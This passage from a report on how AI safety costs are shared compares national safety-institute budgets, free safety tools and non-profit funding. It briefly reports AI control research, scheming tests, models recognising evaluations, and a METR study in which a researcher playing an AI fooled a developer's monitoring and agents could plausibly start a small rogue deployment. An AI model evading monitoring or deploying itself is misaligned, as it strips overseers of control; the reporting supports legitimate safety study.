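From most to least private investment, the six are the United States, the EU, Britain, Canada, Singapore and Australia. The rank correlation between investment and budget per dollar of investment is about −0.6 if Singapore is second to Britain in budget per dollar, or −0.66 if Australia is. As a comparison of safety work with the risk a state's industry creates, this ratio makes the American figure look even worse than the ratio of budget to GDP does.

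### Does American spending run through other agencies?

The centre's budget excludes any spending on AI safety elsewhere in the federal government. An executive order of 2 June 2026 gave AI security tasks to the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (letter from the Office of Senator Budd, 2026). If those agencies test models and study their dangers, the comparison with Britain understates American spending.

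To match Britain's spending as a share of GDP, the United States would have to spend about $680 million a year. Counting all of NIST's AI work instead of the centre alone raises the American total to $56 million, or $1.80 per million dollars of GDP, which is still less than Australia's figure. Other agencies would have to contribute more than $600 million a year to close the gap with Britain.

Public evidence suggests that the US government does not have a well-funded AI safety effort outside CAISI. IFP describes CAISI as the government's main hub for understanding advanced AI. It also reports that the cybersecurity agency still had no access to Anthropic's Mythos model weeks after its release, although the main worry about the model was its ability to carry out cyberattacks. In July, Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told Congress that "CAISI can certainly benefit from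 more resources", as FedScoop reported. He would have had less reason to say this if other agencies were doing the main work with ample money.

General AI funding should not be counted as spending on AI safety. Examples include the $5 billion the White House pledged in July for using AI in scientific research (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*) and the £500 million that DSIT reports for Britain's Sovereign AI Unit.

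Nobody outside government can check how much US intelligence agencies spend on testing advanced AI. ExecutiveGov's *ODNI Discloses $78.1B in FY2026 Intelligence Appropriations* reports that Congress gave the National Intelligence Program $78.1 billion for 2026, but the government publishes only the total. If 0.9% of it went to such testing, the United States would draw level with Britain. A fair comparison would also have to include spending by Britain's own secret agencies, one of which, GCHQ, used to employ the interim director of Britain's AI institute as its chief AI officer.

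Even in the most favourable case, the hypothesis would gain little support. If secret American spending were so large that the United States outspent Britain relative to size, the rank correlation across the six actors would rise to 0.26. With six actors, it would need to be about 0.83 to be statistically significant by the usual test.

### China and the other missing budgets

China's counterpart to the institutes is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which began work in 2025. It is a coalition of existing universities, laboratories and state think tanks, so its members pay for most of their safety work from their own budgets. Some of those laboratories also build large models, and outsiders cannot tell how they divide their staff and computing between capabilities and safety. Chinese law also requires companies to carry out security assessments, at their own expense, before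 they offer many generative AI services to the public.

China would have to spend about $430 million a year to match the share of GDP that Britain spends. Public accounts don't show whether it spends a tenth of that or more than the full amount. If China is added to the six, the correlation is between −0.75 and −0.39 for every place it could take in the ranking.

The same method works for Japan, India and South Korea. France is already included in the EU figure. The result most favorable to the hypothesis would be that China, Japan and India all spend more than Britain relative to their size, and South Korea spends less than the United States. The correlation across the ten actors would then be 0.09. If secret spending also put the United States in first place, the correlation would reach 0.55, just short of the 0.56 threshold for ten actors.

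The missing figures could remove the negative correlation, but they could produce an appreciable positive one only if nearly all of them favoured the hypothesis. That seems very unlikely, because Japan and India would each need to have a larger budget than the British institute's without attracting much notice abroad.

These bounds hold the six known budgets fixed, but the American one may soon change. If Congress grants the full $28 million, the American figure will rise from $0.36 to $0.92 per million dollars of GDP and overtake the EU's. The correlation for the six would then be −0.54 instead of −0.6. IFP thinks the centre needs $84 million to do everything the administration assigns it in its AI plan. That amount would put American spending level with Australia's relative to GDP, and close to Britain's in absolute terms.

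### What other countries get for the money

An institute's budget shows what its government spends, but other states benefit only from the work that reaches them. The American centre has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story. In June, Senator Budd wrote a letter about reports that the government had ordered the centre to stop releasing test results.

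The centre's aims have also become more national. In a March presentation, NIST (2026) listed five aims: encouraging the use of AI in the American economy, shaping international conditions in favour of American AI, tracking competition with China, supporting secure deployment and protecting American AI from adversaries. At least three of these would give the United States a private benefit and other countries little or nothing. If only contributions to a global public good count, $11 million is therefore probably too high.

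British spending has private benefits as well. The institute gets early access to new models, and some AI companies told CFG that they chose to work with the institute because it did the best work. But the institute also publishes its research and releases testing software that anyone can use. Adjusting both budgets for how much they benefit other countries would widen the gap between them.

The American centre has been unstable as well as poorly funded. Its director lost his job in April within days of his appointment, and his successor resigned after a few months. In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. ABC News reports that some observers expect the move to bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money, while others worry that its findings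 will become political.

AI companies, including OpenAI this year, have asked for more public spending on the centre. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a paper from a Washington think tank, describes letters in July and October 2024 in which leading developers urged Congress to give the institute a permanent legal basis. The July letter argued that it would help firms too small to do thorough testing themselves. Large developers could also gain, because public testing takes over part of their burden, although the United States, where most of them are based, takes over very little of it.

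### The network of institutes

Governments also launched a network of AI safety institutes at the Seoul summit in May 2024. CSIS lists its ten founding members as the United States, Britain, the EU, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Canada, France, Kenya and Australia. Members were to coordinate research, share information and develop tests together. In late 2025 the members renamed the network to refer to measurement and evaluation instead of safety, and Britain became its coordinator.

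Members contribute mainly in kind. CSIS observed that cooperation would require staff time, capacity and possibly money, and it urged members to choose goals that justified these resources. It also expected savings, because institutes that divide the work can avoid duplicating research.

Contributing staff time places a proportionally heavier burden on small institutes. Suppose the network requires two full-time staff from each member institute. That is 2% of the staff at an institute of 100 people, but 20% at an institute of ten. A small member may reasonably attend fewer meetings, which would look like free-riding in an attendance record even if it contributed a larger share of its resources than bigger members did.

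The division of labour that CSIS recommended would also make budgets a less reliable guide to who carries the burden. If Singapore tested models in Asian languages for everyone and Britain tested them for cyber risks, each would rely on the other, and the larger budget would not by itself show an unfair burden. As with Olson and Zeckhauser's specialised allies, this is true only if the other members supply something in return.

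### Who pays for shared assessments

The *International AI Safety Report* is the main shared assessment of AI risks. Britain commissioned it after hosting the first AI safety summit in November 2023, and the British institute provides its secretariat. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who sits on the institute's advisory board, chairs the report, and more than a hundred experts contribute to it. About thirty countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN have nominated members of an advisory panel that comments on drafts. The United States supported the 2025 edition but not the 2026 one.

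Britain thus pays for the organisation, while the other participants supply advice and some political backing. Both contributions are small. If the secretariat employed ten people at IFP's figure of $350,000 each, it would cost $3.5 million a year, about 4% of the British institute's budget. If thirty nominees each gave four weeks a year, their time would be worth about $800,000 at the same rate. Each country's share, whether Kenya's or Japan's, would be about $27,000.

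Under the model, we would expect the United States to host the shared assessment, rather than Britain. A shared assessment is close to a best-shot good, which a much larger actor should prefer to provide itself. If the good takes up only a tiny part of each actor's budget and both care about it equally, the larger actor is content to leave the job to the smaller one only when the smaller one's income is at least 37% of its own. Britain's GDP is 13% of America's. The British government must therefore either value the report more, relative to the size of its economy, than the American government does, or get private benefits from hosting it. Canada's and Singapore's spending on their institutes raises a similar question about motives, which is discussed in a later section.

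In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a second assessment body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members serve in a personal capacity and report every year. The Assembly asked the UN Secretariat to support the panel from existing resources, so voluntary contributions have to pay for anything more. In February 2026 the United States voted against appointing the panel's members.

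Work that the UN funds from existing resources still costs its members money. The UN's regular budget comes from assessed contributions, which require each member to pay a fixed percentage based mainly on its national income. The United States pays 22%, China about 20% and Britain about 4%. When a UN official spends a day on the AI panel, American taxpayers nominally bear 22% of the cost, even though their government opposed the panel.

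### One host, gifts or assessed contributions

The same assessment would divide its costs very differently under these arrangements. The table takes an imaginary report that costs $5 million a year.

| | Britain pays as host | UN members pay by the regular scale |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | $5 million | $0.2 million |
| United States | 0 | $1.1 million |
| China | 0 | $1.0 million |
| All other members | 0 | $2.7 million |

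When Britain hosts, it pays 25 times what it would owe under the UN scale. In return it gets a say in the timetable, the staff and the subjects the report covers, and it can start work without waiting for nearly 200 governments to agree. That may well be worth $5 million. The other countries save money but depend on one government's decisions, which is risky. A change of policy in Washington, for example, was enough to end publication of the American centre's results for everyone.

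The Alignment Project raises money through voluntary gifts, which spread this risk over several donors. But gifts bring back the incentives of the 1966 model and are unpredictable. A panel funded by gifts can't promise its staff a three-year contract, and it may hesitate to criticise a large donor.

Assessed contributions come closest to marginal cost sharing, and only they, of the three arrangements, would ensure that the largest states owe the most. The UN scale is not quite proportional to income, because it caps the American share at 22% when the United States produces roughly a quarter of the world's output. It also limits the cost only if members pay. Small members tended to fall behind on their payments in 1961, and today a large member that dislikes a programme can delay its payments or press for cuts.

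Sharing the cost by a fixed scale would make little difference to any government's budget for an assessment that costs a few million dollars. The main advantage would be that no single government could end the assessment by withdrawing. The case for sharing costs is much stronger for testing. Britain's institute costs $88 million a year. If the six states with known budgets shared that sum in proportion to GDP, Britain would pay about $6 million, the EU $31 million and the United States $45 million. The American government now gives its own centre $11 million, so it would have to quadruple its spending and let a foreign institute do the work. It is hard to imagine Washington agreeing to that without some control over what the institute tests.

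## How smaller developers use safety tools released by others

Britain's AI safety institute gives away the software it uses to test AI models, and Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have released safety tools of their own, so a small developer can get many parts of a basic safety system for free. Organisations of all sizes, including frontier developers, use these tools. There is little evidence that small developers spend less on safety because of them, and a free testing tool may even lead some to do work they would otherwise have skipped.

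### What the tools do

#### Classifiers

A safety classifier is a separate, usually fairly small model that labels text or images as safe or unsafe. Meta's Llama Guard 4 does this for users' requests and models' answers, and identifies which of 14 hazard categories any unsafe text falls under. According to Meta's *Llama-Guard-4-12B*, developers can screen requests, answers or both. Screening requests stops harmful exchanges early, while screening only answers gives the main model a chance to handle a dangerous request safely. In some of Meta's tests, screening requests prevented more violations but also led to more refusals.

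Google's ShieldGemma checks text against a written rule. It estimates the probability that the text breaks the rule, and the developer sets the threshold for blocking it. Google's *shieldgemma-2b* reports nearly the same accuracy for the smallest version as for the largest, which is more than ten times its size, so a small developer loses little accuracy by using the cheapest one. ShieldGemma 2 applies the same method to images, according to the *ShieldGemma 2 model card*.

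OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard applies a policy the developer has written and shows the reasoning behind each decision. Traditional classifiers learn from thousands of labelled examples rather than from the policy itself, so developers have to retrain them whenever the policy changes. With gpt-oss-safeguard, developers only have to edit the policy. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (OpenAI, 2025) acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate, and that the reasoning takes time and computing power.

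Free classifiers can make a lot of mistakes. In Meta's tests on English text, Llama Guard 4 caught 69% of unsafe answers and wrongly flagged 11% of safe ones. At those rates, if 10 of every 1,000 answers were unsafe, it would catch about 7 and also flag about 109 safe answers, so 94% of its warnings would be false alarms.

A maker's test results may also be a poor guide to how well a classifier will work elsewhere. Meta's *Llama Guard 3 8B* reports a score of 0.94 out of 1 for Llama Guard 3 on English answers, using a measure that reflects both missed cases and false alarms. Meta's later comparison with Llama Guard 4 used a different test and implies that Llama Guard 3 scored only 0.53. A small developer that borrows a classifier needs to check it on messages from its own users.

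#### Testing and interpretability tools

Inspect is the UK AI Security Institute's framework for testing language models. The user supplies a set of tasks, a procedure for putting them to the model and a way of scoring the answers. According to the institute's *Inspect* documentation, the framework can also run long conversations, let the model use tools and have another model grade the results. The institute offers over 200 ready-made tests with it. Generality Labs, a London non-profit, maintains a collection of such tests called Inspect Evals and now accepts code only from contributors it has approved in advance, according to its *inspect-evals 0.30.0*.

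Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, tests models for worrying behaviour such as deception. An "auditor" model tests another model in invented situations with simulated users and tools, and a "judge" model scores the transcripts. Anthropic's *Petri* says a researcher can test many ideas about a model's behaviour with only minutes of hands-on work. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios. The third version lets users change the auditor without changing the setup of the model under test.

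Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope is a set of sparse autoencoders for interpretability research. These are small networks that break down a model's internal activity into features that people can often recognise. Google DeepMind trained them on its Gemma models, so a developer that builds on another company's model would have to train its own autoencoders.

The table gives the latest version of each tool.

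| Tool | Maker | Latest version | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | Meta | Llama Guard 4 (2025) | Llama 4 Community License |
| ShieldGemma | Google | ShieldGemma 2 (2025), images only | Gemma terms of use |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | OpenAI | First release (October 2025) | Apache 2.0 |
| Inspect | UK AI Security Institute | 0.3.271 (September 2026) | MIT |
| Petri | Anthropic, now Meridian Labs | Petri 3.0 | Open source |
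| Gemma Scope | Google DeepMind | Gemma Scope 2 (2025) | Creative Commons Attribution |

The Apache and MIT licences let anyone use, change and sell the software with few conditions. Meta's and Google's terms are stricter, and both companies require users to accept them before downloading a classifier.

#### A shared project

ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools) is a non-profit that helps companies release and improve safety tools. McKay's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* puts its funding at $27 million, more than half of what the AI Safety Fund and the Alignment Project have raised together. ROOST spent months with OpenAI working out what developers needed and testing and documenting gpt-oss-safeguard. It also runs a community where people who use open safety models can compare results and report problems to the makers. According to ROOST's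 *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency*, OpenAI was the second major technology company to release safety infrastructure through the project.

### Who uses them

The next table shows monthly downloads of six classifiers from Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, on various dates between May and August 2026.

| Classifier | Downloads in a month |
|---|---|
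| Llama Guard 4 | 154,991 |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B version) | 61,673 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, smaller version | 59,013 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, larger version | 5,595 |
| ShieldGemma, smallest text version | 5,037 |
| ShieldGemma 2 | 3,346 |

The figure for the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model comes from OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*. The figure for the smaller model is less certain because it comes from a copy of OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* on another website.

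ROOST's *Open Collaboration in Action* reports 90.5 million monthly downloads for a free image classifier that detects sexual and other unsuitable content, about 300 times the total for the six classifiers in the table. It was released by FalconsAI, which is not one of these large companies.

Inspect had 3.7 million downloads in 30 days, according to pepy.tech's *inspect-ai* statistics page. The count includes automated traffic, such as servers that reinstall the software whenever a programmer changes code, so the number of people using Inspect is much smaller.

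Download counts are a poor measure of reliance for other reasons too. A company may download a classifier once and use it on millions of messages, or use a hosted copy, such as Cloudflare's *llama-guard-3-8b*, without downloading anything. The counts also do not show whether the users are small developers, large ones or students.

Some organisations have said publicly that they use the tools:

- METR, the non-profit that tests AI models, calls Inspect "absolutely central" to its evaluations, in a statement that the UK AI Security Institute published.
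- Apollo Research, another testing organisation, replaced its own framework with Inspect.
- The British institute made Petri a major part of its tests of whether models would sabotage AI research, according to Anthropic.
- Mozilla.ai has written software that makes Llama Guard easier to build into other programs, as its documentation page *Llama Guard* explains.

Large actors also rely on free tools, and not all of these tools come from large developers. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and outside researchers can use and improve the same software. The UK government built Inspect, which had over 50 contributors by late 2024, including frontier developers and other countries' institutes, according to the UK AI Security Institute.

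These examples don't show how much small AI developers depend on the tools. Model cards, the documents that developers publish about their models, would be better evidence than downloads. If a small developer's model card includes Inspect results or recommends Llama Guard as a filter, the developer has at least considered safety and chosen another organization's tool for it. Researchers could count such references across many model cards and compare large and small developers.

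### What a small developer would still have to do

Suppose a company with 15 employees adapts an open-weight model to help teenagers with their homework. The table shows which safety tools released by others it could use for its first release.

| Task | What it could borrow | What it would still have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding what to block | OpenAI's safety policies for teenagers | Adapt them to homework help and local law |
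| Screening messages | gpt-oss-safeguard or Llama Guard | Run the classifier, check its accuracy and handle mistakes |
| Testing for known problems | Inspect and its ready-made tests | Run them on the adapted model and write tests for its own product |
| Looking for unexpected behaviour | Petri | Choose scenarios, read the results and fix the problems |
| Monitoring use | A classifier that flags messages | Employ people to investigate and respond |

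OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) presents the policies in the first row as ready-made instructions for gpt-oss-safeguard. A smaller developer using them would therefore build hardly any of the software itself, and most of its safety costs would be for staff and computing.

The computing costs could be modest. Cloudflare charges $0.484 per million tokens (short pieces of text) of input to Llama Guard 3. A developer that screened 100,000 exchanges a day, averaging 500 tokens each, would pay about $9,000 a year.

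A classifier that reasons about each message costs more to run. OpenAI used up to 16% of its total computing for safety reasoning in some recent launches. To limit the cost, it uses small, fast classifiers to pick out messages that need a closer look. A small developer could copy this method but would still pay for its own computing.

#### Testing the particular model

The company cannot rely on someone else's tests of the original model, because adapting a model can weaken its safeguards. It also has to make its own tests realistic. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) reports that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, which could hide dangerous abilities. Petri has an add-on that tests a model with its real instructions and surrounding software, but only the developer is sure to have access to both.

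The company would also remain responsible if a tool released by another developer failed. Meta supplies Llama Guard without a warranty and disclaims liability for damage. In the documentation, Meta warns that attackers may be able to get around the classifier, and recommends more complex systems for some sensitive subjects, such as defamation and elections.

#### Safeguards for open-weight models

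The table applies only if the company runs the model on its own servers. If it published the adapted model's parameters, users could run the model without the classifier or the monitoring. Testing with Inspect and Petri beforehand could still show that the model was too dangerous to publish, but neither these tools nor the free classifiers would provide a safeguard that lasts after publication.

### Does a free tool replace a developer's own work?

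The 1966 model assumes that an actor can use others' work instead of doing its own. But a testing framework is useful only when someone runs tests with it, so a free framework could lead some developers to spend more on safety.

Suppose a testing framework costs $200,000 to build and another $50,000 to run on a model. A company will test its model only if the results are worth more than $250,000 to it.

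| Value of testing to the company | Spending if it has to build the framework | Spending if the framework is free |
|---|---|---|
| $300,000 | $250,000 | $50,000 |
| $100,000 | 0 | $50,000 |
| $30,000 | 0 | 0 |

The free framework saves the first company $200,000, as the 1966 model would predict. The second starts testing, so its spending goes up. The third does nothing either way. If small developers tend to value testing less in absolute terms, because they have fewer customers and less to lose, many of them could be like the second or third company. Free tools would then reduce spending mostly among larger developers that would otherwise have built their own framework.

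Apollo Research resembles the first company. It had developed its own framework over about a year before switching to Inspect after a three-month trial. *Apollo is adopting Inspect* lists avoiding duplicated effort among the advantages. The switch replaced some of Apollo's own work but did not necessarily reduce its overall spending on safety. Apollo planned to build all its new tests with Inspect, so its staff may have spent more time on tests and less on the software that runs them.

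METR built its own open-source testing platform on top of Inspect, which the British government developed, and contributes improvements to Inspect itself. According to UK AI Security Institute figures, hundreds of users have contributed to Inspect.

It is harder to find evidence that a company tested its model only because a tool was free, since the company would have to admit it. But making the software free has not been enough for every developer. Inspect has been available since May 2024, yet Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral all received an F for risk assessment from the Future of Life Institute in 2026. They may do tests that they don't publish. If they do few, they probably lack staff, expertise or interest. A developer that ignores a free testing tool is not free-riding on it, though it is neglecting safety.

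Some developers with ample resources still build their own safeguards. Alibaba Cloud splits its safety work between the team that develops its Qwen models and the company's security team, according to the Future of Life Institute. This is weak evidence that free classifiers have not replaced in-house work there, though Alibaba has large revenue and counts as a small developer only by its AI capacity.

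Comparing developers' safety spending before and after a tool's release would show most directly whether free tools replace their own work, but developers rarely publish safety budgets. Researchers could instead compare companies by the languages they serve, because Llama Guard 3 supports only eight, including German and Thai but not Japanese or Arabic. If free classifiers replace developers' own work, companies serving Japanese or Arabic speakers should have spent more on their own classifiers than similar companies serving German or Thai speakers. If free classifiers mainly make safety work possible, companies working in the supported languages should screen more messages and spend at least as much on safety overall. Researchers would have to account for differences in national law and in the other tools available.

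If small developers spend less on safety, that may be good for everyone. Ten companies that each build the same framework for $200,000 spend $2 million on something that one of them could have built and shared. The saving is harmful only if it comes from skipping work that each developer has to do for itself, such as testing its own model.

### Why makers give the tools away

Meta hopes that Llama Guard will encourage the industry to adopt the standard hazard categories drawn up by MLCommons, an industry group. A common standard would make different companies' classifiers easier to compare. It would also benefit Meta, which has already designed its classifiers around those categories.

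The licence also brings Meta publicity. A product that contains Llama Guard must display "Built with Llama", and a company that uses Llama Guard to improve another AI model and then releases that model must start its name with "Llama". Any company that had more than 700 million monthly users when Llama 4 came out needs Meta's permission to use Llama Guard. Meta can therefore share the classifier with small developers while withholding it from its largest rivals, so Llama Guard is not a pure public good.

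Google includes ShieldGemma in a toolkit for developers who use its Gemma models, and good safety tools make those models more attractive. OpenAI wanted feedback to help it improve gpt-oss-safeguard. It also argues that developers should get safety tools along with capable models.

Anthropic transferred control of Petri to Meridian Labs so that people would regard the results as neutral. Other developers might reasonably distrust a test run by a competitor, especially if that competitor's models did well. JJ Allaire, who created Inspect and founded Meridian Labs, said he wanted to give governments, researchers and AI companies a technical foundation for working together.

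These private benefits reduce the real cost of releasing a tool, and the makers often need the tool themselves anyway. OpenAI, for example, based gpt-oss-safeguard on a method it had already developed for its own products. Suppose a company spends $5 million on a classifier for its own use and another $500,000 preparing it for release. Only the $500,000 is a cost of sharing the classifier. Counting the full $5.5 million would overstate that cost elevenfold, although the tool might save other developers far more than $5.5 million.

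## Small actors that contribute more than their share

Britain spends far more on its AI safety institute than the United States spends on its equivalent, and several safety methods that large AI developers use came from small non-profits. In the 1966 model, small actors would leave most of this work to large ones. They may do it because they worry more about the risks, gain private benefits, have lower costs or spend someone else's money. Some of these explanations are compatible with the exploitation hypothesis, and others are evidence against it.

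### What Britain, Canada and Singapore gain

Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023 to minimise surprise to the UK and humanity from rapid advances in AI. This mission combines a private benefit to Britain with a public benefit to humanity.

The private benefits include expertise. According to CFG, within 81 days the institute had hired people with over 50 years of combined experience at frontier developers. Ministers can ask them whether a company's claims are true. CFG expected the institute to keep leading the international network, partly because it had access to the latest information on AI advances.

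Influence is another gain. CFG thought that several countries had founded institutes because each wanted to shape international AI governance to its own vision. In a footnote, Olson and Zeckhauser described how allies can trade forces for influence. One ally supplies more forces in return for more say over policy, while another contributes less and accepts a policy it likes less. The first ally then values the alliance more and spends still more on it, and the second spends less. This could well describe Britain, which coordinates the network of institutes and runs the secretariat of the *International AI Safety Report*. Countries that let Britain set the agenda would then be contributing part of their share by giving up influence.

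Canada's institute was a small part of an industrial policy. In April 2024 the government announced C$2.4 billion for AI under the title "Securing Canada's AI advantage". Most of the money was for computing power, and C$50 million, about 2%, was for the institute. Because the government was spending this much to keep researchers and companies in the country, it had a commercial reason to show that Canada's AI is safe.

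Singapore expanded an existing research centre instead of building a new one. CFG notes that the centre has to balance safety against AI innovation and adoption, so some of its budget serves the national economy. Singapore also gains diplomatically from being a place where the United States and China can talk, since it is a small state that trades with both. In 2025 it hosted a meeting at which researchers from those two countries and elsewhere agreed on priorities for safety research.

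These benefits do not explain why the United States spends so little, since it could buy expertise and influence too. It may spend little because it already has them. Most frontier developers are American, so the US government can regulate them directly, whereas Britain needs something to offer before they will let it test their models. But Germany and Italy are in the same position as Britain, and when CFG compared the institutes in 2024, neither had announced much detail about its plans. They may have thought the EU's AI Office was enough.

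Britain's long-term commitment also suggests private benefits. In the 1966 model, an actor adjusts its spending to what others contribute, but Britain fixed its institute's budget until 2030 before it could know what other countries would spend. CFG attributed the institute's speed to strong support from Rishi Sunak, the prime minister who founded it, but the institute has kept its funding since he lost the 2024 election. One leader's concern about AI is unlikely to fully explain Britain's commitment.

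### Non-profits whose work larger actors adopted

The table gives one contribution from each of five non-profit organisations.

| | Contribution | Larger actors that took it up |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Policies that tie a developer's safeguards to the measured abilities of its models | Many AI developers |
| Redwood Research | AI control, which seeks useful work from models that may be trying to get around safeguards | The UK AI Security Institute |
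| Apollo Research | Tests for scheming, in which a model hides its real aims | OpenAI and Anthropic |
| EleutherAI | The Language Model Evaluation Harness, free testing software | Nvidia and Hugging Face |
| Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) | RewardBench, a test of models that score other models' answers during training | Nvidia |

In all five cases, the larger actor benefited from the smaller one's work. The clearest example is METR's idea, which METR says many AI developers have built into their policies, the safety frameworks that the Seoul signatories promised to publish. Adoption shows that safety work also flows from small actors to large ones, but it does not prove that the large actors depend on that work. A company such as Nvidia, for example, could easily have built its own testing software.

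The organisations differ greatly in size. METR lists 25 technical and 7 operations staff, besides its leaders and policy team. According to its American tax filing for 2024, summarised in ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*, it took in $13.6 million and spent $8.2 million, about three-quarters of the US government centre's current budget. EleutherAI began in 2020 as a group of volunteers on the chat platform Discord. Ai2 is a much larger institute that works on AI in general, and it is small only compared with the big developers. In 2025 the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia awarded it $152 million to build open models for science.

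Some of this work suits a small organisation well. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", running without anyone's knowledge or permission, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation. One METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic, playing the part of an AI model, and disabled or fooled the company's monitoring software with modest effort. METR could do the study because it does not compete with the companies, an advantage that none of them could gain with a larger budget. Google, for example, would probably not give an OpenAI employee the same access.

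#### Why income is the wrong measure

A charity devoted to AI safety spends nearly all its money on safety, so the ratio of its safety spending to its income is a poor measure of its generosity. Redwood Research's accounts, from ProPublica's *Redwood Research Group Inc*, show that this ratio can produce very odd results.

| | Income | Spending |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $13.9 million | $2.3 million |
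| 2022 | $12.0 million | $12.8 million |
| 2023 | $10.0 million | $12.6 million |
| 2024 | $22,060 | $2.9 million |

In 2024 Redwood spent 132 times its income, drawing on money that donors had given earlier. At that rate, its remaining net assets of $6.5 million would have lasted just over two years. The 2022 and 2023 figures probably overstate its research costs, since Redwood also ran Constellation, a shared office for AI safety researchers. Comparing burdens requires tracing the money in accounts like these back to the people who supplied it.

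### Who pays for the non-profits

Donations made up 99.7% of METR's income in 2024. In October of that year, METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $38 million for a joint project with RAND, including about $17 million for METR, which is more than METR's entire income for 2024. The Audacious Project collects money from several donors, so even this grant does not show who originally provided the money.

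Other grants are just as hard to trace. Impala's *MODEL EVALUATION AND THREAT RESEARCH INC*, an entry in a commercial database, lists grants to METR in 2024 from the Alignment Research Center, Founders Pledge and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. It gives the largest, from the Alignment Research Center, as over $4.5 million, about a third of METR's income. METR began as a team within the centre, so that grant may have been money that donors had given to it. The other two organisations mainly pass on gifts from wealthy people.

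A few donors fund much of the field. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists five grants from the foundation Coefficient Giving between March 2025 and October 2026, totaling $34.6 million. The foundation also made large grants to Redwood under its earlier name, Open Philanthropy, and its co-founder Holden Karnofsky sat on Redwood's board until November 2023. Most of the foundation's money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Money made at Facebook therefore funds safety research, although Meta, Facebook's parent company, seems to give little to outside safety researchers.

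Governments and AI companies carry part of the burden too:

- METR receives money from the UK AI Security Institute and has a small contract with the European AI Office. A total that included both the British institute's budget and METR's would count some of this money twice.
- Donations to METR are tax-deductible in the United States. If donors saved a third of what they gave, American taxpayers bore about $4.5 million of METR's 2024 income.
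- METR has not accepted funding from AI companies, but it makes significant use of free access to their models. Barnes, in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, added that several companies gave METR, which she founded, free access for research even when it was not testing a particular model.

Barnes also wrote that METR was open to gifts from AI companies' employees, as long as the donors were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding. METR now refuses all donations from employees of frontier developers. This protects its independence from the companies it assesses but reduces its pool of potential donors.

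OpenAI's survey answers suggest that the company pays Apollo Research for tests. If it does, Apollo's position is different, because OpenAI bears the cost and Apollo is a supplier rather than a donor.

Donors therefore fund most of what small organisations appear to contribute. This removes some counterexamples to the hypothesis, because these donors are often very rich. But it does not show that large AI developers carry a disproportionate share. These developers also benefit from the donors' money, and several of them use the methods it paid for. Nor does wealth explain who gives, since many equally rich people give nothing to AI safety.

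### Anthropic before and after its growth

In 2023 Anthropic was a clear case of a small company doing more than its share. It published about half as many of the papers on the Future of Life Institute's list as Google DeepMind did, though DeepMind's parent company had more than 7,000 times Anthropic's revenue.

Investors paid for most of this. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has long worried about AI risk, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. He is also the main funder of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which has recommended grants to METR. Unlike donors, investors can make a profit, and Anthropic's value has risen so much that its early backers probably bore no cost in the end, although they took a risk. If they give some of their gains to non-profits, Anthropic's growth indirectly pays for outside research on its own models.

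Anthropic is no longer small. At the end of 2025 it had about 68% as many AI chips as OpenAI. It still leads the industry on safety, but it does much less for its size than it once did. Its papers per dollar of revenue fell by about 97% between 2023 and 2025, and fell further in 2026.

Anthropic's safety record counted against the hypothesis in 2023, when the company was small. By 2026 the company was large, and a similar record, measured against chips, counted in the hypothesis's favour. But Anthropic had not started to lead on safety because it grew. If size were the cause, its safety effort relative to its resources should have risen with its growth. The founders' concern about safety explains the timing better, since they had left OpenAI and made safety their stated purpose before the company had any revenue.

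Private benefits may matter more to Anthropic now than in its early years, because a reputation for safety is worth more to a company with billions of dollars in sales. Its current spending is therefore weaker evidence of concern than what it did then.

### Can concern alone explain the pattern?

An actor that cares enough about AI safety counts as "large" in the model, whatever its income. So the hypothesis that large actors carry a disproportionate share of the costs could still hold, but for the six states with known budgets that would require a remarkable coincidence.

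When a good takes up only a tiny part of everyone's income, as in the earlier worked example, several actors contribute only if they would each spend almost exactly the same amount if acting alone.

The six institutes cost about $129 million a year in total. If their budgets were contributions to a pure public good, each of the six governments would have to be willing to spend that much alone. Relative to its income, Britain would have to care 7.7 times as much as the United States, Canada 13 times and Singapore 51 times. Differences in concern are very unlikely to cancel out differences in income exactly across six governments, although Singapore may well care more about AI safety than the United States does.

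The calculation wrongly treats each institute's work as a perfect substitute for every other's. Each state gets something from its own institute that it could not get from Britain's. Concern may explain why Britain spends so much, but these private benefits better explain why Canada, Singapore and Australia spend anything.

Concern about AI risk more convincingly explains why the non-profits and their donors contribute. Researchers founded METR and Redwood to reduce risks from advanced AI, and neither has a product whose sales would benefit from safety work. Donors may improve their reputations, but those who give through an intermediary often remain anonymous.

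### Are small actors cheaper, or do their staff pay?

In the model, a small actor can be the largest contributor if its costs are low, and METR and Redwood do seem to have low costs. METR's highest-paid employee in 2024 earned $243,560, and Redwood's earned $314,922. Frontier developers can pay experienced researchers far more, often partly in shares.

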